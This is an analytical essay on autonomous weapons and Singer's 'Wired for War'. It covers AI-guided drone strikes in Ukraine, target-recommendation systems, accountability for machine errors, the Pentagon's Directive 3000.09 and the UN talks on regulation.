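In a "last mile" attack, a pilot selects a target by remote control and software then steers the drone into it. Once the software takes over, jamming the radio no longer protects the target. Singer had predicted that armies would want autonomy for this reason. By January 2026, drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine were sometimes completing the final seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026).

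But the armies also found a way to keep control. Pilots fly some drones through fibre-optic cables, which give the enemy no radio link to jam. The New York Times reporter Andrew Kramer mentions these cables in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). He also writes that drone pilots have become prime targets, a danger missing from Singer's list of pressures. A drone that needs no pilot would keep those people out of danger, which was the original attraction of military robots.

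There is less evidence that drones have started choosing their own targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a Russian drone called the V2U in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The drone selected targets independently in battle, and Ukrainian analysts found no parts that would let an operator control it. Ukraine may have gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim, which it treats as unconfirmed, that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024.

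The best-documented case is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Operators had programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that it then picked its exact target, probably propane tanks, by itself. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

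Evidence suggests that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. They said the one from the fatal strike held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code showing what kinds of object the drone was supposed to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because an ordinary drone can fly to programmed coordinates without a radio. The code is much stronger evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. The Times photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

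UN officials were cautious at first. The day after the article appeared, UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* referred to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones, and Secretary-General António Guterres called the world "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that on 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said he was "horrified" by the reported deaths. It dates the strike to August, the month the Times published its article. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* says that Reuters had not verified the reports and that Russia's diplomatic mission had not immediately responded to them.

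Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that this drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had chosen the petrol station and the type of object to hit. He also says the ability is old. Israel's Harpy flies around until somebody switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into it.

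If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it selected a tank without further human action. But the Harpy is one too, and Sparrow is right that people had left the drone little to choose. The new elements were the civilian deaths and a cheap computer that almost anyone can buy.

It is also unclear whether a pilot would have saved the three people. The software did not mistake them for a target, and a pilot can also fly a drone into a wall. A pilot might have seen people running and turned away, though someone willing to attack a petrol station might well have carried on. Some experts told Kramer that a weapon that can look before it strikes is safer than a shell, which cannot. The strike shows a problem with the Pentagon safety group's idea of letting machines attack objects but not people, since people may be standing next to the objects.

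### Machines that recommend targets

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, thinks humans will stay in charge. His book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) covers the present and the next five years. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he argues that computers can sort through huge amounts of data and give a commander a list of likely targets and suitable weapons, but need human judgement to make sense of what they find. A commander also has to weigh the political consequences of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors. King therefore expects people and machines to work in teams, with a person making the final decision.

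This argument is convincing for a general deciding whether to bomb a city, but less so for a small drone over a petrol station, because nobody consults a diplomat before striking each propane tank. King and Singer could both be right, since people could choose the campaign while machines choose many of the targets.

Many soldiers still share Cohen's view. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He gave permission to fire, his men shot at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The bad decision was made by a human with good equipment. Ramos thinks AI could have helped by spotting contradictions in the reports, but he wants people to make the lethal decisions in ground combat, because software matches patterns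 and can't judge what a child crouching by a road is doing. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing, though the Vincennes and Patriot cases cast some doubt on that exception.

Even when a person makes the final decision to fire, they may have little real control over it. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that AI which helps people choose targets has been deadlier than killer robots. Israel's Lavender system reportedly produced a database of 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza, and the American Maven system has helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day. At that rate, one team working around the clock would have less than 90 seconds per target. Several teams could spend longer on each, so the daily total doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets.

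Moffett also discusses an American attack on 28 February 2026 that hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the target data still listed the school as part of a military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the old data rather than the technology. Analysts working slowly on paper could have made the same mistake, but they might have had more time to notice it.

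Military records could help show whether King or Singer is right about these systems, but counting how often officers reject a recommended target would not be enough. Officers might accept nearly every target because the recommendations are good or because they have stopped checking. It would be better to put known mistakes, such as a school marked as a barracks, into a training exercise and count how many of them the officers caught at different speeds. King's view would look stronger if they caught as many as officers who had drawn up their own lists, and Singer's would look stronger if they missed more as the pace increased.

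If Singer is right about the slippery slope, armies will use drones that choose their own targets even where a pilot could safely have kept control. The exception to human control will have stayed limited if armies use these drones only where jamming or danger to pilots rules out remote control.

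## Rules for autonomous weapons and the book's influence on them

The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, but they don't require a human to choose the target. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, made this point in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, a 2018 talk about his book of that name. An autonomous weapon is therefore not illegal just because it picks its own targets. Singer worried that a machine might not correctly identify whom it was allowed to shoot, and that nobody would be held responsible when it shot the wrong person.

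### Who answers for a machine's mistake

In his 2009 article on the laws of war, Singer imagines the checklist an armed robot might follow. The robot identifies a Soviet-made T-80 tank, confirms that the tank is in an area where the robot may fire, finds no friendly troops or civilians within 200 metres, and shoots. Singer then asks what the robot should do in harder cases, such as when an enemy is hiding behind a child, or is planning an attack but hasn't yet carried it out. Lawyers can argue about such cases for pages, and he sees no reason why they would be easier for a robot.

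Machines also have difficulty recognising surrender. In the 1991 Gulf War, American battleships used a small drone, the Pioneer, to see where their 2,000-pound shells landed. A group of Iraqi soldiers saw a Pioneer overhead and waved bed sheets and undershirts at it. Singer calls this the first time soldiers surrendered to an unmanned system, but people were watching through its camera. Scharre points out that if a machine accepts a white cloth as surrender, the enemy can wave one and keep advancing.

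Scharre also describes a girl of five or six who walked around his sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats and reported the team's position by radio. As he understands the law, she was taking part in the fighting and his team could legally have shot her, but nobody suggested it. He thinks a machine programmed to follow the laws of war would have killed her. Better cameras would not solve this. An army could give its machines stricter rules than the law requires, but someone would have to anticipate cases like hers.

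Singer uses a real accident to show the problem of responsibility. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot at 23,000 feet over Afghanistan saw flashes below and thought someone was shooting at him. He dropped a 500-pound bomb without the permission he needed. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a night exercise, and the bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. The pilot blamed the fog of war, but the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty. Singer quotes a Navy officer who asked who would be accountable if an autonomous aircraft had done the same. It could be the programmers, the squadron's commander, the senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or all of them.

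The comparison is complicated because the pilot had broken a rule by not waiting for permission. If a commander had made the same mistake about the flashes and told him to go ahead, perhaps nobody would have been guilty. The Navy disciplined no one after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although people had decided to fire. Even the F-16 pilot received only a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700. Armies already fail to hold people responsible for many deadly mistakes, and autonomous weapons would make it harder to do so.

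The important decision may come long before the attack. In *Unmanned Systems and Robotic Warfare*, his testimony to Congress, Singer (2010) said that choices made thousands of miles away, or even years earlier, could affect what a machine does. He also said that private contractors did 75 per cent of the maintenance and weapons loading for systems like the Predator. An investigator might have to trace a mistake through several companies as well as a chain of command.

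### Singer's proposals

Singer wrote in 2009 that governments must either ban armed autonomous robots soon or start developing legal answers. He thought the world might ban them as it had banned chemical weapons, simply because it did not want them around. He also suggested banning only certain types, such as robots without metal parts, which would be hard to detect and so most useful to terrorists. If armies went ahead with autonomous robots, he wanted three rules.

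The first rule would let a robot use only non-lethal weapons by itself. It could carry lethal ones, but a human would have to authorise their use. Taken literally, this would forbid systems that can fire automatically at incoming missiles or aircraft, which Scharre said at least 30 countries used. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would have allowed most of these systems.

Singer's second rule would limit a robot's right to defend itself. The Pentagon had held that its drones could even fire first at an anti-aircraft radar that was tracking them. Singer saw some logic in this but thought it led down "a very dark pathway". Destroying the radar may save a pilot's life, but when the aircraft is a drone it saves only the machine.

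Losing an uncrewed vessel can still be expensive. Scharre asked whether the Sea Hunter, a $20 million US Navy ship that can sail without a crew, should let enemy sailors board and take it. China once seized an American underwater drone and returned it after the United States protested. Losing the drone for a while was surely better than killing the people who took it.

The third rule would make people answer for what the machines do. Singer wanted clear records of who designed, made, owned and used each system. A commander would be responsible if a reasonable person could have guessed that harm would follow. By this test, whoever sent the Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could be responsible for the three deaths, even if its software chose the exact target.

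Singer was harder on programmers. He wrote that one who "gets an entire village blown up by mistake" should be criminally prosecuted, not given a fine that his employer's insurance would pay. But careful programmers make mistakes too, and the F-16 pilot, who had ignored his orders, was only fined. It would be fairer to judge both programmers and commanders by what they could have foreseen.

These proposals may seem pointless if armed autonomous robots are inevitable. Singer expected armies to give up control in small steps, and he told Congress that some people compared robotics to the atomic bomb, "a genie that we will not be able to put back into the box". His website lists a 2016 article called "Humans Can't Escape Killer Robots, but Humans Can Be Held Accountable for Them". He sounds more resigned in that title than in his 2009 article, where he still treated a ban as possible.

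If armies will build autonomous weapons unless someone stops them, that is a reason to make rules quickly. Countries could not uninvent the atomic bomb either, but they negotiated limits on it. Singer ends the 2009 article with John F. Kennedy's advice never to fear to negotiate.

He may also have overestimated how much militaries want autonomy. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships by itself, but it withdrew the missile in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told Scharre that the Navy had only a few of them, that they were expensive, and that there seemed little point in firing one without knowing where the enemy was. The Navy also shelved the X-47B, an experimental stealth drone, which Scharre says Navy pilots did not want. Scharre expects reusable drones to remove the objection to the missile, since a drone that finds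 no target can come home.

### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could behave better than soldiers. He has designed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, considered this idea in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the Human Rights Council. He explains that supporters of such robots compare them with real soldiers, who often behave badly, whereas robots don't panic, take revenge or rape.

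A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed might shoot to protect himself. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger shot first. Some lawyers argue that if robots spared more civilians, armies would have a duty to use them. But this advantage depends on something like Singer's second rule, because a robot allowed to fire first to protect itself could make the same mistake as the soldier.

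Arkin's software also has to identify what is in front of it. Heyns doubted that a robot could recognise a wounded man who had stopped fighting, or distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes. The law also forbids attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. This rule is hard to program because the value of a target can change during a battle, and lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done.

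Heyns thought robots might meet the legal standard in some situations, such as a traditional battlefield where they only returned fire, but not in others. Scharre gives the example of a weapon that hunts submarines. A large metal object under the sea is not a civilian site such as a hospital, though it might be a friendly submarine. Arkin's view could easily be right at sea but wrong in a crowded city. Heyns added that even if robots killed fewer people in each war, they could kill more in total by making wars more common.

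### The campaign for a ban and the Pentagon's answer

Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them. Its 50-page report of 19 November 2012, *Losing Humanity*, argued that machines lack the human qualities that help to restrain killing, and that the law would deter fewer crimes if nobody could be held to account. Singer had raised the same problem of accountability, but he thought the law could make programmers and commanders responsible, and Human Rights Watch was much less hopeful about that.

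The Pentagon issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, two days later. It required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Exceptions included non-lethal electronic attacks on equipment and the supervised defence of bases and ships against fast attacks. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

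Campaigners disagreed about what the directive meant. *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, a post by the robot arms control group ICRAC, described it as clearance to develop autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, accepted that the directive set some limits but complained that senior officials could waive them and that the policy might expire after five years. Both were right, because the directive let developers proceed if their weapon passed the review.

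The directive came two days after *Losing Humanity*, too soon to have resulted from it. Heyns pointed out that the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch used the same basic definition of an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon issued a new version of the directive in January 2023. It kept the requirement for human judgement, the senior reviews and the possibility of a waiver, and added the department's ethical principles for AI. The officials doing the review still have a great deal of discretion over what level of human judgement is "appropriate".

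### What influence the book had

The book helped get people talking about military robots. The House Oversight Committee's *Rise of the Drones* (2010) lists Singer among the witnesses at a hearing on 23 March 2010. Another witness, the law professor Kenneth Anderson, called the book "seminal" in *House Subcommittee Hearing on Drone Warfare* (2010), a blog post written before the hearing, and said it had put robotics and war "squarely on the table". Anderson later wrote about the law on robot soldiers.

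At the hearing, Singer asked whether the Geneva Conventions, written in 1949, could govern the use of a drone to hunt an insurgent who deliberately hides among civilians. He told the committee that laws might need updating but did not say what the new ones should be. He did not promote his three rules or ask for a ban.

United Nations experts also used the book. Heyns cites it in at least nine footnotes. He uses it to support both the fear that robots will make war easier to start and the hope that they can wait for an enemy to shoot first.

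It doesn't show that Singer inspired Heyns's main recommendation, that countries suspend some work on these weapons while they discuss them. Heyns says he is repeating and strengthening a 2010 proposal by his predecessor, Philip Alston, for a group of experts. Alston's United Nations report cites *Wired for War* for the history of unmanned weapons. The report's list of people who had begun to examine the legal and ethical concerns includes Arkin and Robert Sparrow but not Singer.

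Human Rights Watch also cites the book, in a footnote that defines robots as machines that sense, think and act. Heyns cites the same page for the same idea. Human Rights Watch could have taken the definition from many other places, and the footnote lists another book that uses it.

Evidence that the book influenced the Pentagon is weaker. Singer had plenty of access to the armed forces, and *Full Site Text* says he served on a US military advisory group and a NATO board concerned with unmanned vessels. The book was also on officers' reading lists. None of this shows that he changed a policy. Directive 3000.09 treats some non-lethal weapons more leniently, as Singer had suggested, but the Pentagon could have thought of that without him. A draft or a drafter's recollection that mentioned the book would be much better evidence.

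Scharre might have been a link between Singer's book and the Pentagon's policy, since he worked on the policy and later wrote about the same subjects as Singer. The similarity between their books doesn't establish that link. Scharre doesn't mention Singer in his Carnegie Council talk, but this isn't strong evidence against a link, because speakers leave out most of what they have read.

### The Geneva talks and the new command

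Governments first debated fully autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, after Heyns presented his report. Twenty countries spoke, for up to three minutes each, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that 117 countries agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts the following May under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms.

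Progress was very slow. Scharre said in 2018 that the diplomats had spent about five weeks on the subject in five years. They spent the first year just convincing everyone that they weren't discussing remote-controlled drones.

On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

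This matters for Singer's third rule because a nonbinding text could encourage countries to keep records and hold commanders responsible, but would not oblige them to put anyone on trial. The countries that followed it would probably be the ones that already wanted to do these things.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target for it to start operating by 1 October 2027. If both timetables hold, the command will start about a year before the experts in Geneva finish. Despite its name, the command could mostly use drones that people steer. How often officials waive the reviews in Directive 3000.09 would be better evidence of its approach to human control.

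Singer still writes about who is responsible for these weapons. His website lists a 2024 article called "Humans must be held responsible for decisions AI weapons make" and one from June 2026 called "AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might". Both titles emphasize people, as his third rule did. None of the titles of the recent articles listed there mentions a ban. According to the site, he has advised Skydio, a drone maker, so he has had a business connection to the industry whose products he writes about.
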